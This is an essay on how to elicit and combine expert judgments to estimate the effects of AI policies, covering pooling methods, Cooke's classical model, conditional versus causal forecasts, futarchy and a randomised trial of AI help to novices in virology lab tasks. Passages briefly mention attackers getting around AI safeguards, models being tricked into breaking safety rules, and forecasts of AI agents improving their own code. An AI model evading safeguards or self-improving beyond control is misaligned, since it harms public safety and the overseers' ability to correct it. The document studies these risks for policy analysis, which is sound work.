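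All these questions concern how AI ability changes a parameter. To find out what a policy does, an analyst would have to change several things.

The first is the researchers' assumption that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they get around its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. This is reasonable for estimating how bad things could get. But the identity rule works by denying people access, so it has no effect under this assumption. Experts could estimate the rule's effect only if the questions let access vary.

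Experts would also have to make a different comparison, holding AI ability fixed, say at the level expected in 2028, and judging each parameter with and without the policy. Asking them directly how much the policy changes each parameter would also help. An expert may be quite sure that the identity rule stops about a quarter of attempts, but unsure how many attempts there will be. If she gives only yearly totals, she might say 100 to 400 without the rule and 70 to 300 with it. Those ranges overlap so much that the rule might seem to do nothing.

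The number of questions can stay manageable. Asking about ten parameters at one level of AI ability, for three policies and the option of doing nothing, takes 40 questions, fewer than the nine experts answered. Most policies affect only some of the parameters, which would shorten the list further.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

An analyst could skip most of this and ask each expert one broad question about how much the policy would reduce yearly losses. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mostly favour narrow questions because they are easier to think about and show where a risk comes from. They concede that experts answering a broad question can draw on knowledge they can't spell out, and that a chain of narrow steps will miss some routes attackers could take.

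The broad question has its biggest advantage when people react to one another. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. Companies that lose a lot of money will spend more on defence, and after a while the criminals will have used up the easiest targets. An expert who estimates total losses can allow for all of this. A model that multiplies ten separate answers leaves these effects out unless somebody builds them in, however carefully the ten questions are worded.

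Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. If the experts agree on all ten parameters but would disagree about total losses, they disagree about how the parameters fit together. The organisers settled that on their own when they built the model, so the published range would be narrow and would leave out the experts' biggest disagreement.

Small errors also compound when factors are multiplied. An expert who overestimates each of the four factors in the identity rule's effect by 10% overestimates the product by 46%, and reports 40% instead of 27%. The errors partly cancel if she is too high on some factors and too low on others, but an enthusiast for the policy will probably be too high on all of them.

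The broad question is a problem because each expert may answer it about a different future, or even a different policy, as in MIT's survey. Averaging over many imagined futures is reasonable when forecasting total losses, since nobody knows which future will come. The case for averaging is much weaker when estimating the effect of a policy, because the government will adopt only one policy.

Narrow questions also make it easier to compare policies. From the estimate "losses would fall by 20%" alone, an analyst can't work out what would happen if the government doubled the number of inspectors, because that requires a separate number for compliance. Asking narrow questions and asking directly for the overall effect work best as a check on each other. If the answers to the narrow questions multiply to 27% but the same experts say 10% when asked directly, either the model or the experts' direct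 answers leave something out, and the analyst can go back and ask the experts which.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts judge that a policy would reduce losses by 5%, 30% and 80%. A model with a single slot for the effect needs one number, and the usual ways of getting it disagree:

| Pooling method | Pooled effect | Yearly saving on losses of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38% | $38 million |
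| Median | 30% | $30 million |
| Geometric mean | 23% | $23 million |

If the policy costs $33 million a year, it is worth adopting according to the mean but not the other two methods, even though the experts' answers are the same in each case.

The mean is the right figure for someone who wants the expected saving and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. It counts extreme answers in full, so if the third expert had said 95% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to 43%.

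The median is the middle answer. It would stay at 30% whether the highest answer were 31% or 99%, which is useful if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, like the starfish estimate. But if the optimist has noticed something the others missed, using the median loses that information.

The geometric mean is the cube root of 5 × 30 × 80. It suits quantities that people misjudge by factors, so that guessing double the true value is about as likely as guessing half. That might be true of the number of criminals who will try something, but the geometric mean is an awkward choice for a policy effect. A single answer of zero makes the pooled effect zero, whatever the other answers are, and the method doesn't work if an expert thinks the policy would do harm. The result also depends on whether we pool the losses prevented or the losses that remain. The three experts think 95%, 70% and 20% of the losses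 would remain, and the geometric mean of those figures is 51%. That implies a reduction of 49%, more than twice the 23% above. The mean and the median give the same answer either way.

No method of combining the answers removes the disagreement. None of the three experts believes the mean of 38%. One may think that nearly all the criminals will switch to another tool, and another that they will give up. If so, the useful next step is to find out how easily criminals can switch, but a reader who sees only the 38% would not know this. If the three experts had said 36%, 38% and 40%, the mean would be the same, but a government could rely on it much more.

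Ranges are harder to pool than single figures, and the most natural method, averaging the limits, works badly. The IDEA guide uses this method, averaging the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for the effect is 0% to 10% and another's is 60% to 80%. Averaging the limits gives 30% to 45%, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Cooke and colleagues, who give a similar example, call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". The alternative is to average the experts' probability distributions, so that half of the probability comes from each expert. The result has one peak near 5% and another near 70%, which fairly represents what they think. The IDEA guide acknowledges the evidence against averaging the limits but keeps the method because it is simple and participants understand it.

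Even people who only want a single figure do better with distributions, according to the same paper by Cooke and colleagues. They looked at 49 studies in which experts had answered questions whose true answers later became known. In one of them, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but when the researchers averaged the distributions and took the middle of the result, it came close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions. (The paper describes this as a 46% reduction in error. Going from 1.46 to 1 is a reduction of 32%, so even specialists in this field mix up relative changes.)

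When the effect has several parts, pooling the experts' answers part by part can give a result that none of them believes. Suppose one expert thinks an identity check would stop 90% of the criminals who face it, but that 90% of those would find another route. A second expert thinks it would stop only 10%, but that just 10% of those would find another route. Leaving coverage and compliance aside, both experts believe that the rule prevents 9% of attempts. An analyst who averages each part first gets 50% stopped and 50% displaced, and so concludes that the rule prevents 25% of attempts, nearly three times what either expert believes. Working out each expert's overall effect before pooling avoids this error. SaferAI's simulation does this by taking all the parameters in any one draw from the same expert.

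### Weighting experts by their record

So far, every expert's answer has counted equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Besides the main questions, experts answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst computes two scores from the answers.

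The calibration score, which Colson and Cooke call statistical accuracy, measures whether the truth falls where the expert says it will. The three values divide the possible answers into four zones, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write p for these shares, s for the shares in which the truth actually fell, and N for the number of questions. The analyst computes

2N × Σ s ln(s / p),

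adding over the four zones, and looks up how often an expert with perfect calibration would get a result at least that large by bad luck. (The lookup uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is the score, so 1 is the best possible and a score near 0 means that luck is not a believable excuse.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers all the answers anyone might reasonably give. The score for one question is Σ p ln(p / r), where r is the share of the flat distribution in each zone, and the analyst averages this score over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

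Two hypothetical experts each answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For each question, expert A typically gives the three values 10, 30 and 60, and expert B typically gives 10, 20 and 30.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four zones | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.002 |
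| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Expert B's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true answers lie outside them. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds or more, while information scores vary only by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. In practice, the method also gives no weight to experts who score below a cutoff.

Most experts do badly on these tests. Of the 530 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, about three quarters scored so low that a statistician would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated. The experts had established reputations and were answering questions from their own fields.

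Cooke and colleagues tested whether weighting helps by setting the weights with about 80% of each study's test questions and using the rest to compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one. They held questions back because scoring the weighted panel on the questions that determined its weights isn't enough to show that weighting helps. They repeated the comparison for every possible split. The weighted panel had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of such a result would be about two in ten million.

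The weighted panels improved on the equally weighted ones by giving much narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. For someone who worries mainly about false precision, this trade is less attractive than "better in 42 of 49" makes it sound.

The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which questions the analyst used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their evidence supports the method and not any particular set of weights. The method also often gives one expert all the weight, as one version did in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. The result then doesn't show how much the panel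 disagreed, which a policymaker may need to know.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether a good score reflects lasting skill or luck. They shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, so that each shuffled "expert" had a mix of different people's answers. If experts didn't differ in skill, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So the differences between experts are mostly real, although the researchers estimate that they may be due to chance in about a fifth of the panels. Cooke invented the method and has a stake in the answer, but the data are public.

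Cooke's Classical Model also takes work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. An analyst has to decide whether to use it before the first interview, because Cooke's scores require fixed percentiles and the IDEA protocol's lowest and highest values are not fixed percentiles.

### Test questions for AI policy

Test questions are useful for judging experts only if they resemble the real questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts beat other people only on questions from their own field, and that scores on almanac questions about general knowledge don't predict how well experts do in that field.

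The closest precedent to judging a policy is a study of the Great Lakes by Rothlisberger and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe. Nine experts estimated what fishing and water supply would have been worth if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. The 13 test questions, by contrast, were about real quantities, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats landed in 2006. Calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. The weighted estimate was a loss of $138 million a year. The test questions showed that those two experts were good at estimating quantities such as fish catches, but not whether they were good at estimating what the lakes would have been worth without the invasive species.

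AI policy has the same problem, and the four parts of an effect suggest some ways around it:

- For coverage, an analyst could use unpublished incident records and ask what share of last year's attacks relied on a particular company's AI model.
- For compliance, she could send 50 test customers with invalid documents to the companies that already promise to check identities, and ask the experts how many will get access.
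- For efficacy, she could use an unpublished experiment in which hired testers tried to get past a safeguard with and without stolen documents.
- For displacement, she could find an older restriction, such as one on buying dangerous chemicals, and ask how much sales rose at sellers it didn't cover.

Only the last two kinds of question test whether someone can judge what a measure changes. An expert may know how many attacks there were last year but have no idea how many a law would have prevented, so a test using only the first two kinds would reward the wrong skill. Good questions of the last two kinds are scarce, and many need records that companies keep private.

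Colson and Cooke also cite a warning by Granger Morgan, a researcher on risk and policy, that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Displacement is such an outcome. If every expert fails the questions about it, the analyst should probably give it a very wide range, because weighting the experts by their scores would only favor the luckiest.

### When a regulator asked twelve experts about air pollution

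The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using expert judgments of effects in its regulatory analyses two decades ago. Air pollution rules prevent deaths by reducing fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and reach deep into the lungs. To estimate a rule's benefit, the agency has to know how many fewer people die when the concentration of these particles falls. Unlike anyone studying AI policy, it had large studies that followed real people. Until then, it had based its estimates of uncertainty mostly on the margins of error in those studies.

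According to EPA, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences questioned this practice in 2002. A study's margin of error doesn't cover the possibility that something other than the particles caused some of the deaths, or that researchers mismeasured people's exposure. No single study could settle such doubts, so the panel suggested expert judgment as one way to put a number on them.

EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) was the result. The abstract of *Expert judgment on the mortality impact of ambient fine particulate matter* describes structured interviews with 12 leading experts, each of whom gave a probability distribution for the effect of particles on deaths. The experts' uncertainty ranges were wider than EPA's, and their central estimates were potentially larger, so the agency's usual figures may have been too low.

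On the opening page of its report, EPA says the findings should be used only to describe the uncertainty in estimates of the benefits of reducing particle pollution. Six outside reviewers, including Granger Morgan, commented on a draft (Mansfield and Patil, 2006, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*).

One weakness of the elicitation was that the organisers chose the experts from nominations by their peers. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance. Fine particles were also an easier subject than an AI policy, because the experts only had to judge how far cleaner air would reduce deaths, and didn't have to guess whether factories would obey a rule or move their pollution elsewhere. Even so, 12 leading scientists with large studies to draw on gave wider ranges than the regulator had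 been using. If a panel on an AI policy gives a narrow range with far less evidence, the most likely explanation is overconfidence.

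## Why a forecast given a policy is not the policy's effect

Even when a panel of experts is well calibrated and an analyst combines their answers properly, the result can be wrong as an estimate of a policy's effect because the experts answered a different question. Suppose the analyst asks, "How likely is a major attack in 2028 if the government adopts the identity rule?" Taken literally, the question is about futures in which the government adopts the rule, not about what the rule does. Governments often pass laws because things have got worse, so an expert who has to assume that the rule exists can reasonably infer that attacks have increased and raise her estimate.

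Her answer is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some event has happened. To find the policy's effect, we instead need the probability of the harm if somebody imposed the policy on the world as it is. Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X) and the second as P(Y | do(X)), where Y is the harm and X is the policy.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death a little at most. A stranger's vitamin D level is therefore very useful for betting on their survival, but a decision about whether to buy pills should rest on the trials.

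### Two kinds of world

Suppose we think it equally likely that we live in a dangerous world, where the risk of catastrophe is 10%, or a safer one, where it is 2%. A policy would cut the risk by 30% in either world, to 7% or 1.4%. By the time the government decides, it will know more than we do, so it will adopt the policy with probability 0.8 in the dangerous world and 0.2 in the safer one.

Out of 100 possible futures, 50 are dangerous, and the government adopts the policy in 40 of those. It also adopts the policy in 10 of the 50 safer futures. The average risk in the 50 futures with the policy is therefore

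(40 × 7% + 10 × 1.4%) / 50 = 5.9%,

and in the 50 futures without it,

(10 × 10% + 40 × 2%) / 50 = 3.6%.

Imposing the policy in all 100 futures would make the average risk 4.2%, and ruling it out in all of them would make it 6%. The policy therefore cuts the risk by 30%, as its supporters say, but comparing the two conditional forecasts makes it appear to raise the risk by more than 60%.

The forecasters in this example made no mistake. Better information about the two worlds or better calibration would only give them more confidence in the 5.9% and the 3.6%. The trouble is that the two worlds differ by a factor of five while the policy changes the risk by less than a third, so even a modest link between danger and adoption can hide the effect:

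| Chance of adoption (dangerous world, safer world) | Risk given the policy | Risk given no policy | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 63% increase |
| 63%, 37% | 4.9% | 5.0% | almost none |
| 50%, 50% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 30% reduction |
| 20%, 80% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 70% reduction |

In the last row, the error makes the policy look more effective than it is. This could happen if the governments that regulate AI are also the ones with good police, careful companies and well-funded laboratories. An expert who pictures such a country when asked to assume that the law exists will credit the law with the effects of the police, companies and laboratories too.

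An unconditional forecast doesn't supply the missing baseline either, because it already includes the chance that the government will act. In the original example, that chance is even, so the forecast would be 4.7%. An analyst who compared it with the 4.2% would conclude that the policy does very little.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 survey of experts, produced one of the few figures for what named AI safeguards would achieve. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI enabled half of all non-experts to perform a specified laboratory task, and fell to 0.4% with the same assumption and two sets of safeguards. In the first set, developers keep the files of the most advanced models private and protect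 the models against users who try to trick them into breaking their safety rules. In the second, the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

Going from 1.25% to 0.4% is a relative reduction of 68%. The study's abstract mentions a rise to 1.5% just before the 0.4%, and comparing those two figures by mistake gives 73%. The 1.5% belongs to other assumptions about AI, such as a high score on a virology test. The 0.4% is for both sets of safeguards together, so it doesn't show whether private files or checks on customers would reduce the risk more.

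Whether the 68% is a causal effect depends on what the experts thought they had to imagine. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says that the experts first had to assume the AI ability and then say how their forecasts would change "depending on mitigation measures being in place". The first step helps a great deal because it holds AI's abilities fixed, and a sudden jump in those abilities is an obvious reason for governments to act.

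But "being in place" leaves open how the measures got there. One expert might imagine that governments passed the screening law after a near miss, which would suggest that more people are trying to do harm. Another might imagine governments that have taken biological risks seriously for years, and so unknowingly assume better surveillance and faster vaccines too. The abstract's phrase, "conditional on the adoption of", has the same gap. Listing safeguards right after describing a danger invites people to think about how well the safeguards would work, so most of the experts probably gave something close to a causal answer. But the question didn't tell them to, and we can't tell from the answers alone which experts did.

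The assumption about AI is also hard to reconcile with the first set of safeguards, the protections on AI models. If AI has already enabled half of all non-experts to do the task, those protections have presumably failed or came too late. Experts could resolve the conflict by reading "enabled" as "would enable, if nobody stopped it". Those who read it literally would have estimated that the protections reduce risk less.

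The 68% has a separate problem, which is purely arithmetic. The summary describes the 1.25% and the 0.4% as what "the median expert thinks", as if one person had given both. The middle answer to each question may come from a different person, and the reduction between two medians need not be the median reduction. Three invented experts show how far apart the two can be:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
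|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Expert C | 5% | 0.3% | 94% |
| **Median** | **1.25%** | **0.4%** | **20%** |

The medians of the first two columns match the real study and suggest a reduction of 68%, but two of the three experts believe the reduction is 20%. If expert B had instead gone from 1.25% to 0.1%, and expert C from 10% to 0.5%, both medians would be unchanged, but the median reduction would be 92%. Calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median avoids this problem.

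This matters more when experts disagree a lot about the starting point, and on this subject they do. A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and forecasters an almost identical question about 2028, except that it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times higher. The error bars on the 2025 study's chart of risk under different AI abilities show only the uncertainty about the median. They shrink as more people take part, even if the participants disagree as much as before.

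Some of the 2025 study's questions can't have a causal answer. The experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. It rose because a high score would be a sign of what AI can do, and perhaps of how fast it is improving, not because the score itself would infect anyone. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that score, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. If the 1.5% were the effect of the score, forecasts should then have moved to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey later and still got 0.3%. Their respondents were different people, and some may not have known about the test result, so the comparison is loose. But it fits the idea that passing the test early would have greatly surprised the first group and was no longer news by the time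 of the second survey.

Questions like this help someone who wants to know which warning signs to watch for. They mislead only when an analyst enters the difference between the two answers in a risk model as the amount of risk a policy could prevent.

### A workshop in 2023

An earlier attempt to forecast the results of AI policies shows both parts of the problem. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. The institute, a non-profit, had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the participants' median answers.

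The workshop's participants estimated the largest effects for programs that wrap a language model in code so that it can act on its own, and that might learn to improve that code. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without restrictions on how models can call themselves through their developers' interfaces, 67% with those restrictions, and 60% with an added ban on openly releasing powerful models. These are relative reductions of about 26% and 33% from the 90% estimate, and the workshop's organisers concluded that the policies could have a high impact for those worried about self-improvement.

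The participants gave the first policy a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027 and the pair a 5% chance. These low odds make the forecasts with the policies much harder to interpret than the 90% forecast without them. A future without the restrictions is more or less the ordinary future. But if the United States passed a law that almost nobody expects, other things would have to be different too, and the forecasters had to guess what they were, such as whether something frightening had happened.

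On another question, the workshop's participants put the chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 at 10%, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. The bar for such a catastrophe was low, since a disaster counted if it led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern. If we use these figures in the two-world example, with a 30% chance of adoption in the dangerous world and 10% in the safer one, the risk is 5.6% with the policy and 5.5% without it. A policy that cuts the risk by 30% would then appear to do nothing. Whether the workshop's 90% and 67% contain a similar distortion depends on what five or six people had in mind.

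The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. An average of five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". Some are also hard to reconcile. The participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% without limits on computing power and 68% with them. Yet their median for the number of developers at the forefront when AI first transforms the economy was four, with an upper quartile of seven. The two questions may refer to different years, but few forecasters would be comfortable holding both views.

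### Markets on the results of policies

People have debated this problem most in discussions of prediction markets. In such a market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. To forecast the result of a policy, an organiser can run two markets on the same harm, one that counts only if the government adopts the policy and one that counts only if it doesn't. Once the government decides, the organiser refunds everyone in the market that doesn't count. The economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions by comparing two such prices, and called this futarchy.

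In 2022, a play-money prediction market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The price implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thinks traders were probably worried that NATO and Russian planes would clash, which would be an effect of the zone. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and likely to take other risks. These conditional forecasts don't show how much of the difference came from the zone itself and how much from what declaring it would have revealed. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made the same point with an invented American election in which one fact about North Korea influenced both who won and whether there was a nuclear attack.

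The problem can remain even if the market makes the decision, so that the government's private reasons no longer matter. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the trader gets her money back. If somebody discovers that B always lands heads, she wins her bet.

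Suppose one policy is certain to cut losses by 30%, and another has equal chances of cutting them by 50% or not at all. If the government will learn whether the second policy works before it decides, it will adopt that policy only if it does. The forecast reduction given adoption is therefore 50%, but imposing the second policy today would cut losses by 25% on average. A government that trusted the forecast and acted at once would choose the second policy, even though the first has a larger expected effect.

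In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased, but denies that the flaw is fundamental. In a real experiment with the two coins, traders did bid coin B far above coin A until the organiser revealed what B was. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before someone decides. He therefore recommends that the organiser let insiders trade, announce the moment of decision in advance, and decide straight after reading the price. When the right moment is unclear, he would make waiting one of the options. This is good advice for the two rules above, because a government that waits before choosing can expect a reduction of 40%, with an equal chance of ending up with either rule.

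Part of Dynomight's answer is a proof that no payment rule makes traders bid what they believe if the organiser refunds everyone when the price ends below some threshold. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bets stand but disagree about what would have happened in the cases that end in refunds. Any bet is then worth the same to both, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement.

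A company that commits to following its own market may be able to meet Hanson's conditions, but a parliament voting on an AI law does not. The date of its vote is uncertain, it takes advice from intelligence services that don't trade, and it votes partly in response to recent failures. Dynomight's warning to treat prices like observational statistics therefore seems right for AI laws, even if Hanson is correct about what a better institution could do.

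### Deciding by lot

Adopting the policy at random removes the bias, because the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on the state of the world. In the two-world example, random adoption corresponds to the row of the table with equal chances of adoption, where the apparent effect is the true 30%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reviews the formal version of the argument, which is that always choosing the action with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honest forecasts, but a partly random rule can.

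Deciding at random would sometimes force a government to adopt policies it believes are bad. Dynomight would keep this rare by rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organiser decides freely, with the prices as advice. On 20, the bets stand and a coin decides. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* lets chance decide only once in a thousand times. Commenters objected that nobody would research a bet that is nearly always void, and that a company could manipulate a price at almost no cost. The post's defence is that the organiser can offer rewards a thousand times larger, since it rarely has to pay them. But traders would still have to tie up their money, and the scheme works only for decisions that the organiser controls.

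In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a variant that does less harm, since it only rejects at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, and occasionally dropping a good policy is less harmful than adopting a bad one. One reader replied that the market would have to single out the random rejections, and the two-world example shows this. If traders bet on all futures without the policy, including the random rejections, the risk in those futures rises only from 3.6% to 3.8%, and the policy still looks harmful. If they bet only on the random rejections, the risk is 8.4%, because these come from the futures in which the government wanted the policy, and 80% of those are dangerous. The risk with the policy is 5.9%, so this comparison gives a reduction of exactly 30%.

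Another option is to forecast something that doesn't depend on the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts predict an observable stand-in for an action's consequences. The organiser can then pay them no matter which action it takes, so it can always choose the one that looks best. For the identity rule, the stand-in might be the share of hired testers who get past the checks in a pilot that will run whether or not the rule is adopted. Somebody still has to judge what that share implies for losses across the economy, but that is a smaller judgment than the original one.

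### Putting the question to experts

An analyst who interviews experts doesn't pay them according to what happens, so she can ask about a hypothetical coin flip. She could ask, "On 1 January 2028, a coin decides whether the identity rule takes effect. Until that day the two futures are identical, including how capable AI is, how many criminals use it and how worried the government is. How many successful attacks do you expect in 2028 if the rule takes effect, and how many if it doesn't?" This makes clear to the experts that the coin, rather than any of those conditions, determines whether the rule takes effect.

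Asking experts to imagine that a coin flip decides whether a law passes has its own weakness. A law adopted by chance may work less well than one a worried parliament fought for, because companies obey more willingly and inspectors get bigger budgets when people care. An expert who takes the coin flip seriously might therefore assume low compliance. The question should state which of these conditions come with the law. For instance, if the policy includes money for inspectors, its cost should include that money too.

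The analyst can also fix the state of the world before mentioning the policy, as the 2025 study did with AI ability. In the two-world example, she would ask for the risk in each world with and without the policy. The answers would be 7% with it and 10% without it in the dangerous world, and 1.4% and 2% in the safer one. She must then weight the two worlds equally, because they were equally likely before anyone mentioned a policy. If she instead uses the 80% and 20% that apply once the government has acted, the bias returns.

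Holding other factors constant works only if the analyst includes everything that influences both the policy and the harm, and nothing that the policy changes. Dynomight dislikes the market version, with separate prices for, say, a recession and no recession, because it is so easy to hold the wrong things constant. For the identity rule, the analyst should hold constant AI's abilities on the day the rule starts. If she also held the number of attempts at 200 a year, she would exclude most of the rule's effect, and the experts would correctly give a small estimate of what remained.

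A precise date also helps. If the question is about a law that takes effect next month and attacks over the following two years, those attacks can't be the reason for the law. But the government may still have acted on a warning that the experts haven't seen, so the question still needs the coin.

All of this would still be necessary even if forecasters were much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts of catastrophes from several leading AI models, which by its account now approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters. It also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and presents such questions as a way to study policy interventions. AI models can answer far more questions than people can, so an analyst could ask them the coin question for hundreds of policies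 and every plausible state of the world. But if she asks what will happen "if the law passes", even a perfect forecaster in the two-world example will answer 5.9%.

The imagined coin makes the answers harder to check, because the analyst can compare only one of the expert's two figures with the actual number of attacks in 2028.

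## How accurate judged effects have been

A randomised trial lets researchers check both of an expert's figures, with a measure and without it. They choose by lot who gets a treatment and observe the outcomes in both groups, so they can see how far off any forecast of the effect was. Nobody has run such a trial on a law against severe AI risks. The closest is a trial of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse, and 77 people forecast its result.

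### A laboratory trial and its forecasters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They attempted a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a statement of each goal, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

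The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI managed all three, and so did four of the 77 people with it. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these success rates before the results came in. The table shows the median forecasts. (The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups.)

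| | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.8** |

Most forecasters expected too many people to succeed, with or without AI, but only the forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, about nine people would have succeeded on average, and five or fewer would have succeeded by chance about one time in eleven. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people would have succeeded on average, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been below one in a million.

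It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were wrong about the *effect*, because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two success rates, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

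Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, after seeing the results. It puts the ratio for the three core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. At 21 of the 22 stages of work that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the stage. AI probably helped a little, and the trial mainly refutes the idea that more than a quarter of beginners would get all the way through.

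The virologists did worst at predicting the success rates, but the ratio between their two medians, 1.33, nearly matches the statistical model's 1.32. The ratio is what matters in a risk model that multiplies its parameters. This is weak evidence of insight, because there were only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a ratio of medians may not match any individual forecaster's ratio. But which group forecast best depends on whether we score the level, the difference or the ratio, and the superforecasters did best on the level.

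Reversing this comparison gives an estimate for a policy that kept beginners from using AI at all. Going by the median forecasts, the policy would lower the success rate from 27% to 12%, a relative reduction of 56%. With the statistical model's ratio of 1.32, the reduction is 24%, and the credible interval runs from a 57% reduction to a 45% *increase*. Both estimates cover only the efficacy part of a policy's effect. The organisers blocked AI on the participants' computers, and all but four of the 76 people without AI reported not using it during the study. Under a law, people could still download a model at home, so even a perfect forecast of this trial would leave coverage, compliance and displacement to judgment.

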